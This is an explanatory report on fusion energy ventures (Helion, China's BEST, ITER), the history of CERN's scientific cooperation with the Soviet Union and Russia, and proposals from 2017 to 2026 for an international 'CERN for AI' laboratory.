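Helion, a company near Seattle, has promised electricity sooner than any other. It has raised about $1.5 billion, and investors valued it at $15.5 billion (Neuhauser 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*).

Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* explains that Helion's machine, unlike a tokamak, forms a ring of plasma at each end of a tube, fires the two at each other at up to 1.6 million km/h, and compresses the merged ring with magnets. The plasma then expands and pushes back on the magnetic field, which generates a current directly in the surrounding coils, so Helion needs no steam or turbine. The company claims to recover more than 95% of the electricity.

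That figure determines how much fusion energy Helion needs. Suppose a pulse starts with 50 megajoules, the most that the capacitors of its latest prototype, Polaris, can store. If the machine recovers 95% of that energy, fusion only has to replace the missing 2.5 megajoules for it to break even. If it recovers 80%, fusion has to replace 10 megajoules. These figures ignore any losses in turning the fusion energy into electricity. Helion could therefore, in principle, sell electricity with a Q well below 1, without reaching any of the other three milestones.

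Helion has missed its main deadlines so far. It originally expected its Polaris machine to produce net electricity (more than it uses) as early as 2024. In July 2025 it said Polaris was on track to generate electricity later that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). By September 2026 it had changed the goal from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion said "net electricity" was poorly defined, but other fusion companies commonly use the term.

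The company announced in 2026 that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C, a record for a private machine. Neither result shows how much energy Polaris recovered.

The date for Helion's first power station, Orion, has moved too. In 2023 Helion agreed to open the plant by 2028 and to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by the following year, with financial penalties if it failed. On its website, Helion now promises only "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the term. One of the company's directors told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 megawatts in 2028. By November 2026 the target for full power was the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

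Some physicists doubt the design can work. John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, thinks colliding the rings so fast will make them unstable and destroy the magnetic field that holds them together. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough's models are out of date and that the pulses end before many instabilities can grow.

Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, and his colleagues object to a different assumption, that the nuclei will stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion's projected gains depend on this temperature difference, but collisions between nuclei and electrons tend to even it out. Helion again answers that its pulses are fast enough to avoid the problem. Timothée Nicolas, a French physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion to cover its losses, although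 he calls himself a pessimist about fusion companies in general.

These arguments depend on what happens inside Helion's plasma in less than a millisecond, and Helion publishes very little about it. Helion has also long not disclosed Polaris's electricity output, which makes the critics' case more plausible. Outside measurements of the electricity entering and leaving Polaris would resolve much of the dispute. Helion would need Orion's meter readings, including everything the plant consumes, to support a claim that it has won on electricity.

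Other companies are further behind. Zap Energy, also near Seattle, has raised $330 million and begun work on conventional nuclear fission as a hedge, according to GeekWire. Pacific Fusion recently broke ground on a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

### China

China has working tokamaks as well as plans. In January 2025 EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, held a plasma at 100 million °C for 1,066 seconds, a record at the time. The following month WEST, a French tokamak next to ITER, held a plasma for 1,337 seconds. In 2025 HL-3, China's largest tokamak, heated the nuclei in its plasma to 120 million °C and the electrons to 160 million °C, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026).

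None of these experiments used tritium, so they produced almost no fusion power. EAST ran for more than twice as long as ITER's planned pulses, but its operators heated the plasma from outside throughout. The experiments showed that operators can control a hot plasma for a long time, as they would need to with a burning plasma, but not that the plasma would heat itself.

China's next machine, the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST), could overtake ITER on long pulses. It is meant to study deuterium-tritium burning over long periods under reactor conditions, according to *紧凑型聚变能实验装置项目园区交付使用* (Chen, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Workers in Hefei have begun assembling its main layers, working outwards from the vacuum vessel to the thermal shield and the large magnets.

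Assembly was more than half complete in October 2026, and China plans to finish construction by the end of 2027 and demonstrate power generation with deuterium-tritium fuel around 2030, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper with little reason to dwell on delays, so these dates deserve at least as much caution as a private company's.

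If BEST keeps to this schedule, it will start using tritium about nine years before ITER. But neither state report gives a target for Q, and BEST could produce some fusion power for several minutes without reaching the Q of 5 that a burning plasma needs. A "demonstration" of electricity generation may also use more electricity than it produces. Published figures for Q and pulse length would show whether BEST had sustained a burning plasma, and a full account of the plant's electricity use would show whether it had generated more than it used.

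China is also preparing for a much larger reactor. In 2026, its engineers tested a 582-tonne magnet that stores three times as much energy as a comparable ITER magnet (Li and Tao, 2026, *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*). Sixteen of these magnets would produce a field of 6.5 tesla at the centre of the plasma, well below SPARC's, so this design relies more on size than on very strong magnets. The same team also tested a high-temperature superconducting coil for the magnet that will drive BEST's plasma current.

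In 2025 China put much of this work under a new state company, China Fusion Energy Co, with 15 billion yuan (about 2.1 billion dollars) in registered capital. It belongs to the China National Nuclear Corporation and manages the institute that runs HL-3. China's official target is much more cautious than those of American companies, though many Americans fear its programme is ahead. It aims for commercial use by 2050, roughly 20 years after CFS and Helion hope to sell electricity.

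Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it spends on fusion. The most quoted figure is about 1.5 billion dollars a year, which was nearly twice the American fusion budget. J. P. Allain gave it to the Wall Street Journal in 2024 as head of the US Department of Energy's fusion office. He was well informed, but he had an interest in a larger American budget and did not publish a calculation. Construction is also cheaper in China, so even an accurate dollar figure would understate what the money buys. The machines in Hefei are better evidence of China's commitment than any spending estimate.

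### What the rivals owe to ITER

ITER's supporters argue that its rivals are moving quickly partly because of ITER. The argument is strongest for China, which as a member can learn from the whole design while paying only a small share of the cost. The institute building BEST also made one of ITER's ring-shaped magnets under an agreement with Europe, and in 2019 a Chinese-led consortium won a major contract to assemble the tokamak.

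China evidently still finds ITER useful. In September 2026, China Fusion Energy Co signed a cooperation agreement with ITER at an event in Vienna. Chinese officials there proposed that countries buy fusion components jointly and agree on common engineering standards. Speakers at the event said engineering problems were now the main obstacle and existing international arrangements focused too much on research.

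American companies owe ITER less. CFS did use one of ITER's most important products, a formula for how well a tokamak holds its heat, which physicists worked out for ITER in the 1990s from measurements on many machines. SPARC's predicted Q of 11 depends on that formula. But ITER's huge orders for niobium-tin wire did not create the supply of tape that SPARC's magnets need. CFS also owes a great deal to Alcator C-Mod, a publicly funded tokamak at MIT, according to *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026). Helion's design grew out of work that Slough did under small contracts from NASA and the US Air Force. The companies depend on public science much as Celera depended on the public genome data, but ITER produced only part of that science.

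ITER has tried to become more useful to private fusion companies. In 2024 it held its first workshop for them and began a programme to share its technical knowledge. It has also released some of its plasma-modelling software. The companies can learn a lot from its experience with suppliers and regulators, and from its mistakes with welding and cooling pipes, which few of them could afford to repeat.

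They also need help with tritium, which barely exists in nature and decays by half every 12 years. A power station that runs on deuterium and tritium would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with material that turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. ITER plans to test several designs for this. Troy Carter, who heads the fusion division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the industry has not seriously addressed such problems and hopes national laboratories will solve them.

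Even so, CFS could well beat ITER to a Q above 1 and perhaps to a Q near 10, and BEST has a credible chance of beating it to a long burning pulse. Even if SPARC and BEST are several years late, they should produce results before ITER's members reach their 2036 deadline for extending the agreement. The case for finishing ITER will be much stronger if the two machines fail. If they succeed, the members will have to decide whether ITER's larger plasma and tests of tritium production are still worth the cost.

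## Scientific cooperation with Russia, from Dubna in 1956 to 2026

Russia will have a say in whether ITER continues after 2042. The European Union has imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it is still building the reactor with Russian help. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. Opponents of that decision point to the Cold War, when CERN worked with Soviet physicists for decades.

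### The institute at Dubna

The Soviet Union showed some interest in joining CERN. A Soviet official recalled in a memoir that delegates to a 1955 conference in Geneva informally proposed Soviet membership and that CERN's scientists turned them down. CERN's official position was that it would admit no new members for at least two years. But French and Yugoslav physicists had invited Poland to consider joining, which made Moscow suspect an attempt to divide its allies, according to Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto (2025), in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*.

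That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet atomic ministry, advised against joining CERN. He believed the United States was behind it, and warned that socialist countries could pay for its equipment and still lose access in the event of "possible complications". He recommended a separate eastern laboratory that could sign its own agreement with CERN.

The Soviet Union and ten other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research on 26 March 1956 at Dubna, north of Moscow. Like CERN, it was an international organisation for peaceful research in nuclear and particle physics. Representatives of its member states met in a Committee of Plenipotentiaries, much as CERN's members met in its council.

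In practice, the Soviet Union dominated the Dubna institute. It occupied a formerly secret Soviet site with two Soviet accelerators, one of them still unfinished, whereas CERN's founders had chosen a new site outside any national programme. According to CERN Courier, the first director was Soviet, with a Polish and a Czechoslovak deputy. The founding delegates voted to leave "Eastern" out of the institute's name and proposed "International", but the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee chose "Joint".

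Dubna's larger accelerator reached 10 GeV, a record at the time. A Soviet visitor gave CERN's John Adams a bottle of vodka to drink when CERN broke that record. The Proton Synchrotron did so in November 1959, and Adams sent the bottle back with a photograph of the evidence inside, according to the Dubna institute's publication *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*.

By 1976 Dubna had more than 6,000 staff, about 900 of them scientists, according to *Dubna*, a flattering account in the IAEA Bulletin. China and Albania, which had both fallen out with Moscow, were no longer members. The Soviet Union had built its next big accelerator elsewhere, at a national institute near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, that answered to a Soviet state committee.

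### Equipment in exchange for access

In 1957, one of Dubna's deputy directors suggested the first exchanges with CERN. CERN's member states agreed in December 1959, on condition that the exchanges were reciprocal. Three Soviet physicists arrived in Geneva in July 1960, and three people from CERN went to Dubna in February 1961.

The Serpukhov accelerator made a much bigger exchange worthwhile. In October 1967 it reached 76 GeV, nearly three times the energy of CERN's largest machine. The Soviet institute lacked some of the equipment needed to make full use of that energy, and CERN knew how to build it.

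*Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (Lock, 1975) sets out the terms that CERN and the Soviet side signed on 4 July 1967. CERN would design, build and install a fast ejection system, which steers protons out of the ring towards an external target. It would also supply a separator, which picks out one kind of particle from those the protons produce. In return, physicists from CERN's member states could run experiments at Serpukhov in joint teams with Soviet colleagues. A committee of six scientists from each side supervised the work.

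Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, so CERN needed permission to send some of its equipment to Serpukhov. Its managers sorted the equipment by country of origin and asked each government. The European governments agreed, and Swiss officials interpreted their own rules generously. The United States refused to let CERN send a laser and some similar items, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find substitutes.

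At one stage, about 100people from CERN, including families, were living near the Soviet accelerator. The ejection system delivered its first beam in February 1972. Joint experiments had begun long before, with simpler equipment. In one, physicists found that particles called positive kaons became slightly more likely to interact with protons above about 30 GeV. Later experiments at CERN and in the United States found a similar rise for other particles, according to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003).

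The terms changed once the West had more powerful machines. An American accelerator reached 200 GeV in 1972, and CERN was building the Super Proton Synchrotron. Soviet physicists now wanted access to CERN, and its managers asked them to contribute money and equipment. A protocol signed in 1975 initially allowed only one joint electronics experiment at CERN at a time.

### Did science keep a channel open?

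Schukraft claimed that CERN had kept open one of the few channels between citizens across the Iron Curtain. Between 1968 and 1975, about 50 Soviet scientists came to CERN each year, and about 90 from CERN and its member states went the other way. Many became friends, according to Lock, who helped to run the exchanges. But the numbers were small, and the Soviet government decided who could travel. In 1976 it refused to let Sergei Polikanov, a physicist at Dubna, bring his family to CERN while he did an experiment there.

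The exchanges continued almost unchanged after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Equipment for the first joint experiment had left CERN in July, and the experiment ran for about a year. Directors and senior scientists from both sides met in Austria in September. In 1978, an American physicist wrote in Physics Today that neither the invasion nor the Vietnam War had caused any "basic slackening" of American exchanges with the Soviet Union.

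Western scientists reacted more strongly when the victim was a colleague. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Yuri Orlov, an accelerator physicist who had founded a human rights group, to seven years of forced labour. American physicists cancelled a joint symposium in the Soviet Union, but by the following June they were planning to attend a workshop there, according to Physics Today's *Orlov jailing*. One of them, Leo Kadanoff, said they had to weigh the value of scientific contact against that of protest. At CERN, staff formed a committee to campaign for Orlov and questioned the collaboration with Moscow, but it continued.

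The biggest interruption came in 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and the Soviet government exiled the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from Moscow. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings with its Soviet counterpart for six months, according to *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* (1980). The US government also postponed high-level exchanges. In March, Physics Today reported that a steady flow of scientific exchange had become "a slow trickle".

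Even then the two academies kept talking about disarmament and international security. In June and August 1980 the Americans proposed regular discussions of these subjects. A secret file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) records that the Soviet party leadership approved a visit by the American academy's arms control committee that December. This is good evidence that scientists could keep a political channel open during a crisis, but they did so through academies that discussed weapons directly, not through a shared accelerator.

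There is much less evidence that the accelerator exchanges influenced governments. The people who ran the exchanges thought they had diplomatic value, but had an obvious interest in thinking so. Politics influenced the exchanges in at least one case, in 1974, when CERN's managers put off renewing their Soviet agreement until they knew the outcome of East-West negotiations on European security.

Fusion is a better example of influence, since contacts among scientists helped put it on the agenda of the 1985 summit. This led to ITER but did not change either side's military policy. According to CERN's *Yuri Orlov*, former members of the Orlov committee credit international pressure with Orlov's release to the United States. If they are right, protest helped at least one scientist, though contact with CERN may have given the protesters more influence.

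### CERN's break with Russia

On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it backed the management's decision to suspend exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus. It also stopped CERN from granting research associations to anyone else from institutes in those countries.

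Scientists who already worked on the experiments could continue for the time being. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) explains that the agreement with Russia renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. In June 2022 the council said it intended to let the agreement expire. It confirmed this in December 2023, when it also decided to end the agreement with Belarus. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, so CERN had more than two years to prepare for the departure of people who had helped to build and run its detectors.

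Courthouse News reported that nearly 7% of CERN's roughly 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions when the war began. That would be about 1,200 people, though fewer probably lost access in 2024 because CERN had already stopped admitting new researchers with such links. Access depended on a researcher's institution rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a French university could stay.

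The large detector collaborations also argued over whether to list Russian institutes as affiliations on their papers. Some members did not want to appear beside institutes whose heads had supported the invasion. In February 2023 the collaborations decided to keep all authors' names but omit the affiliations of those at Russian and Belarusian institutes. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, instead dropped everyone's affiliation.

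CERN's council decided separately about Dubna, and in 2024 it let the agreement with the institute continue, although the institute is in Russia and Russia is by far its most important member. It helped that the institute is an international organisation and was not covered by the agreement with the Russian state. Lock had noticed a similar advantage in 1975, when Dubna's scientists could propose experiments at CERN without the new agreement that Soviet national institutes needed. Vannikov's plan for a separate laboratory thus preserved a link with CERN almost 70 years later.

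### The arguments over suspension

The council explained in its first resolution that CERN's founders had wanted to bring nations together for peaceful research, and that one country's aggression against another violated the values behind that aim (CERN (2022)). Ukraine was also an associate member, with scientists on many of the experiments. Later that month the council condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. It also expressed support for the many Russian physicists who opposed the war, but most of its measures made no exception for them.

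Science4Peace, a forum of physicists, argues in *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024) that CERN was wrong to exclude Russian institutes. The forum says that scientists are not responsible for their governments and that many Russian physicists signed petitions against the war. It also objects that Russian institutes had paid for equipment they could no longer use. One detector, for example, contains brass from melted-down Russian navy shells. Vannikov had warned of a very similar outcome in 1955.

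In the forum's most practical argument, Ali and colleagues ask whether countries in Asia, Africa or South America will invest in a future laboratory that may later shut them out. CERN should take this seriously, because it hopes to attract money from outside Europe for its next collider. So far, though, there is little evidence that the decision has deterred anyone. In 2026, China's leading collider physicist was still offering to join the collider project if CERN approved it.

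Science4Peace suggested that CERN let the excluded scientists keep their access to data and, through Dubna, continue working at the laboratory. In a later submission to the European strategy for particle physics, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2025) proposed letting anyone take part who agreed to do only peaceful civilian research. That would protect individual scientists, but it does not fully answer the council's objections to what Russian institutions had said and what the Russian state was doing.

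The history of the Cold War only weakly supports either side. Scientific contact survived several crises but rarely changed what governments did, and the boycotts were short. CERN's suspension has not ended the war, but people could reasonably support it without expecting that, on the grounds that an organisation with Ukraine as an associate member should not carry on as before.

### Why ITER and the space station held

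Four of Russia's largest scientific partnerships with the West had very different fates after 2022.

| Project | How a partner can end its involvement | Russia's contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Let the agreement expire, with six months' notice | Scientists and detector parts | Ended in 2024 |
| European-Russian Mars rover | Stop before launch | Rocket and lander | Ended in 2022 |
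| ITER | Leave, except for Euratom; nobody can expel another member | Magnets and other components | Continues |
| International Space Station | Withdraw with a year's notice | Living quarters, engines and fuel | Continues |

The European Space Agency (ESA) suspended the rover mission in March 2022, six months before the planned launch. The rover was ready, but Russia was supplying the rocket and most of the lander. ESA decided to build a new lander and aimed for a launch in 2028. Replacing Russia's contribution meant a delay of about six years, which was feasible because the rover could stay in storage.

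Russia and the United States could not have separated their parts of the International Space Station without endangering it and possibly its crew. Russian engines and fuel do much of the work of keeping the station in orbit, although American cargo ships have also raised its orbit. The American side generates electricity that the Russian side uses. Russia announced in 2022 that it would leave after 2024, but later agreed to stay until 2028. Although the treaty let either side leave with a year's notice, both stayed, mainly because each needed the other's equipment every day.

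CERN was in a much easier position because the Russian detector parts were already installed and worked whether or not Russian physicists had access to the data. It lost expertise and future contributions, but its collider could keep running.

ITER depended on Russia both legally and technically. According to Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, the other members cannot expel a country, and they would need Russia's consent to add a rule allowing expulsion. Europe, as host, cannot withdraw.

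When the war began, ITER was also waiting for a Russian magnet coil nine metres across that weighed 200 tonnes. Russia had planned to ship it in May 2022. Although the project was technically exempt from the sanctions, according to Research Professional News, European sanctions on Russian ships delayed the coil until November. A senior scientist on the project said the tokamak "will not work" without it, according to SpaceWar. ITER could presumably have ordered another, but that would have taken years.

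ITER's technical dependence on Russia falls with each part Russia delivers, as CERN's did, though Russia also supplies parts of the vacuum vessel and measuring equipment. The legal barrier to removing Russia stays the same, so its place in the project depends increasingly on the treaty.

### The dispute of September 2026

In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked how the European Commission planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. They pointed out that the EU's plan to stop depending on Russian energy did not mention fusion. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, confirmed that the EU could not exclude Russia, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*.

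The argument returned in September 2026, when Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) called the EU's reliance on Russian expertise and technology a dilemma, because fusion had become one of the EU's strategic priorities. Andersen reported that several members of parliament wanted to know whether the EU would phase out that reliance.

The relationship had become more visible that summer. In June ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where Soviet physicists built the first tokamak. According to ITER, the agreement covers joint research, information exchange and training for young scientists. In July Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the reactor site with a large delegation.

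The treaty explains why Russia is still a member, but it did not oblige ITER to sign a new agreement with a Russian institute. CERN had ruled out this kind of new collaboration in March 2022. ITER's managers may have thought the agreement would help them work with a member they could not remove. They also still value Russia's contribution. Alain Bécoulet, one of ITER's deputy heads, credited the project's good progress to all its partners, "including Russia" (ITER).

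Critics have a stronger case against Russia's role in ITER than they had against its role at CERN, because Rosatom, the state nuclear company, oversees much of the work. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* reports that the company also helps maintain Russia's nuclear weapons and supplies conventional weapons that Russia has used in Ukraine. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception and criticizes the growth of Russia's role as a supplier during the war.

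But the EU's nuclear exceptions extend beyond ITER. It has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector as a whole (Mukhina, 2026, *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*). In September 2026 a German environmental group was suing to stop Rosatom from helping to make fuel at a plant in Lingen. ITER's scientific purpose and treaty therefore only partly explain its exemption, since the EU has also tolerated ordinary commercial dealings with the same company.

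As of early December 2026, Russia remained a full member of ITER and held a veto, so European governments that want to reduce its role will need its agreement to finish the experiment.

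## Proposals for a CERN for AI, 2017 to December 2026

A joint AI laboratory would need rules for admitting partners and, as CERN and ITER learned with Russia, for ending their participation. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ on these rules, and even more on what the laboratory would do.

### How the label spread

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, made one of the first proposals for a CERN for AI in The New York Times in July 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small to solve AI's hardest problems and companies were too interested in their own products. He suggested an international project to teach machines to read, whose results would belong to the public. By October 2023 he was more concerned about safety. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, he pointed to deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) in Slovakia's recent election and said he still favoured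 a CERN for AI safety.

In Europe, the idea began as a response to a shortage of researchers. In 2018, the computer scientist Holger Hoos and others launched CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories. In a Times Higher Education report that December, quoted in CLAIRE's *Media Coverage*, Hoos said European universities were losing researchers "at an alarming rate". About 1,400 AI experts already supported the network, which hoped to build a central hub on the scale of CERN. CERN's founders had also worried about losing researchers, but to America rather than to industry.

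CLAIRE planned to link the hub to laboratories across Europe. Researchers across the network would develop ambitious projects together and then scale them up at the hub. CLAIRE also wanted funders to judge researchers by their track record instead of asking for long proposals. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated infrastructure, and for "pre-competitive" development, which stops before companies turn research into rival products.

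The label became much more popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) noted that political leaders in Britain and the United States were now discussing a CERN for AI. But many of the new supporters wanted something quite different from a shared facility for scientists.

There is no agreed count of the proposals for a CERN for AI. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects, according to the author's comment on the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The author wrote the comment with the help of an AI model, so the count deserves some caution. The same author finds that advocates usually don't distinguish between the versions. BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* adds that it is often unclear whether a proposal is meant to make AI safer or more capable.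 It warns that the comparison with CERN can make people think they already know how to run such an organisation.

### Four different laboratories

The Legal Priorities Project's *International AI institutions* sorts proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, including joint research, setting standards, enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. Most proposals for a CERN for AI involve joint research for one of four purposes.

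| Purpose | What members would share | What would happen to the leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public research computing | Processors, data and engineers for scientists | Little would change |
| Safety research and testing | Safety experts and access to advanced models | They would open their models to outside researchers |
| A European competitor | A laboratory that builds its own advanced models | They would have a new rival |
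| One joint project | All of the most advanced development | They would join it or stop |

These purposes can conflict, so an argument for one of these laboratories is not necessarily an argument for the others. If companies are racing to build more powerful models and neglecting safety, a European competitor could make the race worse, while a single joint project is supposed to end it. A shared computer for scientists would probably not affect the race much.

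### Safety research and a world monopoly

In July 2023 a group including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities described two separate bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The proposed AI Safety Project, modelled partly on CERN and ITER, would give leading researchers the computing power and engineers they needed to study how to make AI safe. The Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced AI or buy access to it, partly so that poorer countries could benefit.

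*International Institutions for Advanced AI* acknowledged that the safety project might not get enough access to companies' models and might take safety researchers away from the companies where they could do more good. The paper also acknowledged that the collaborative would have trouble sharing its best systems widely, because people could use them to cause harm, and that many of the societies it was meant to help would struggle to make use of AI.

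Access is probably the hardest problem for a safety project. Physicists at CERN study collisions that their own laboratory produces, but AI safety researchers mostly need to study companies' models, and the companies have commercial and security reasons to refuse access. An international laboratory could train its own models, but it would then need almost as much computing power as the companies and would itself be advancing the technology.

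That October Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more radical body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so, share the benefits among themselves and keep the laboratory highly secure. Companies could still develop AI for narrow purposes.

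MAGIC would need a monopoly on advanced AI development, because a country that stayed out and kept building advanced AI would defeat the purpose. CERN has never had such a monopoly, since American and Soviet laboratories were free to build rival accelerators. The MAGIC proposal deliberately omits how to persuade governments to accept a ban on other advanced AI development and how to enforce it.

### Bringing the companies inside

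Miles Brundage contributed to the paper by Ho and colleagues while at OpenAI. He later suggested, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project to develop AI safely, securely and in the interest of the whole world. He is not sure this is the right overall plan but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

Merging the companies' efforts is attractive mainly because none of them would then lose its lead by stopping to test a model properly. But if one strong company or country stayed out, the project would face the same pressure to hurry that the companies face now.

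Brundage's project could spread its computers over several countries. This would make it harder for any one host to seize the whole project and would give more governments a visible return on their money, but it would also give spies more sites to attack. CERN's designers did not have to weigh this risk, because CERN makes its results public.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made similar suggestions for several years. In January 2026 he again said he would like scientists to take the last steps towards AGI together, much as physicists collaborate at CERN, and acknowledged that this would require international agreement. His support matters because he runs one of the companies that would have to join. But he made no commitment on Google's behalf, and Google has continued to compete.

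Also in January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a design for a joint project led by the United States. The design draws on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global communications satellite network. The United States would have 52% of the votes.

With that share, the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. To reach two-thirds, it would need about 15 more percentage points, slightly less than a third of the 48% its partners would hold between them. At ITER, by contrast, every member can veto the most important decisions.

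Giving the United States a majority is a concession to its bargaining position. It has most of the leading AI companies and little reason to hand control of them to a council that could outvote it. But the partners would be paying for a project they could not control and would have to trust the United States to respect their interests after AI had made it even more powerful. Voting rules could protect them only on decisions that required more than a simple majority, and only if the United States followed them.

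### Laboratories for countries that are behind

Some proposals start from the opposite assumption, that the United States will not share its lead. In November 2025, a blueprint hosted at the University of Oxford called on "bridge powers" to develop advanced AI together. These are countries with strong economies and good researchers that could not keep up with the United States or China alone. They would join forces mainly to avoid depending on other countries' AI.

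The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticizes earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on using AI in science. The centre wanted a laboratory that would produce world-leading "trustworthy" models, and thought it could win Europe a share of the market worth trillions of euros. This forecast is optimistic because it assumes that the laboratory would catch up with the leading companies and that customers would pay more for models they could trust.

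The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* asks for 35 billion euros over three years, mainly to secure enough computing. That is almost 12 billion a year, about eight times CERN's annual income. If Germany paid the same share as it does at CERN, it would owe about 7 billion euros over the three years.

Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* explains why the think tank asked for so much money so soon. It says the cost of developing a frontier model is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, and it cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train such models from 2027. If a training run cost 1 billion dollars in 2027, at that rate a run would cost 3.5 billion in 2028 and about 12 billion in 2029. These three runs would fit within the three-year budget of 35 billion euros, although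 the laboratory would also have to pay for experiments and staff. A fourth run, in 2030, would cost about 43 billion dollars, roughly as much as that entire budget.

A European laboratory would therefore need a large source of income by its fourth year, or a discovery that let it build good models much more cheaply. CERN could run its accelerators for decades on a fairly steady budget, but an AI laboratory funded that way would fall further behind each year while costs kept rising this quickly.

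The design differs from CERN's in other ways too. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* recommends basing the researchers in one place, with one to five separate computing sites. Friendly countries outside the EU could take part, and the participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned these recommendations into an institutional blueprint with a budget of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years.

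The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme managers choose projects themselves and can quickly drop those that fail. The think tank wants to avoid the consensus decision-making of CERN's detector collaborations because it thinks this approach hurt earlier European ventures. But the governments paying billions for the laboratory might not want to give its managers so much freedom, especially if that meant losing a project in their own country.

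Security needs would also make the laboratory different from CERN. The think tank expects spies and thieves to target the laboratory, and wants it to do sensitive research in-house, including work with both civilian and military uses. CLAIRE's original plan faced less of this problem because scientists could publish most of what they did on a shared public computer.

### What the European Union did with the idea

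In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council in the programme for her second term. The council would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. The Commission has since divided the work among several programmes, none of which closely resembles CERN.

The first was for computing. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models, and described the partnership behind them as "akin to a CERN for AI" (Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise 200 billion investment in AI*). The EU would mobilise 20 billion euros for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI* reports that each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times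 as many as the EU's existing "AI factories".

The word "mobilise" matters because the EU did not plan to pay for all of this itself. The 20 billion was part of a target of 200 billion euros for AI investment. *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, called the source of the money "the big unanswered question" and expected much of it to come from private investors. EU officials declined several requests to discuss their progress in finding contributors. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes problems with the data on both the EU's spending on AI computing and private investment, which make it hard for outsiders to track the money.

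The Commission invited bids for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026, almost a year and a half after the announcement. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted up to seven, with up to 10 billion euros from the EU and national governments and at least 20 billion from private investors. Industry will lead them, and their users will include companies, universities and public authorities.

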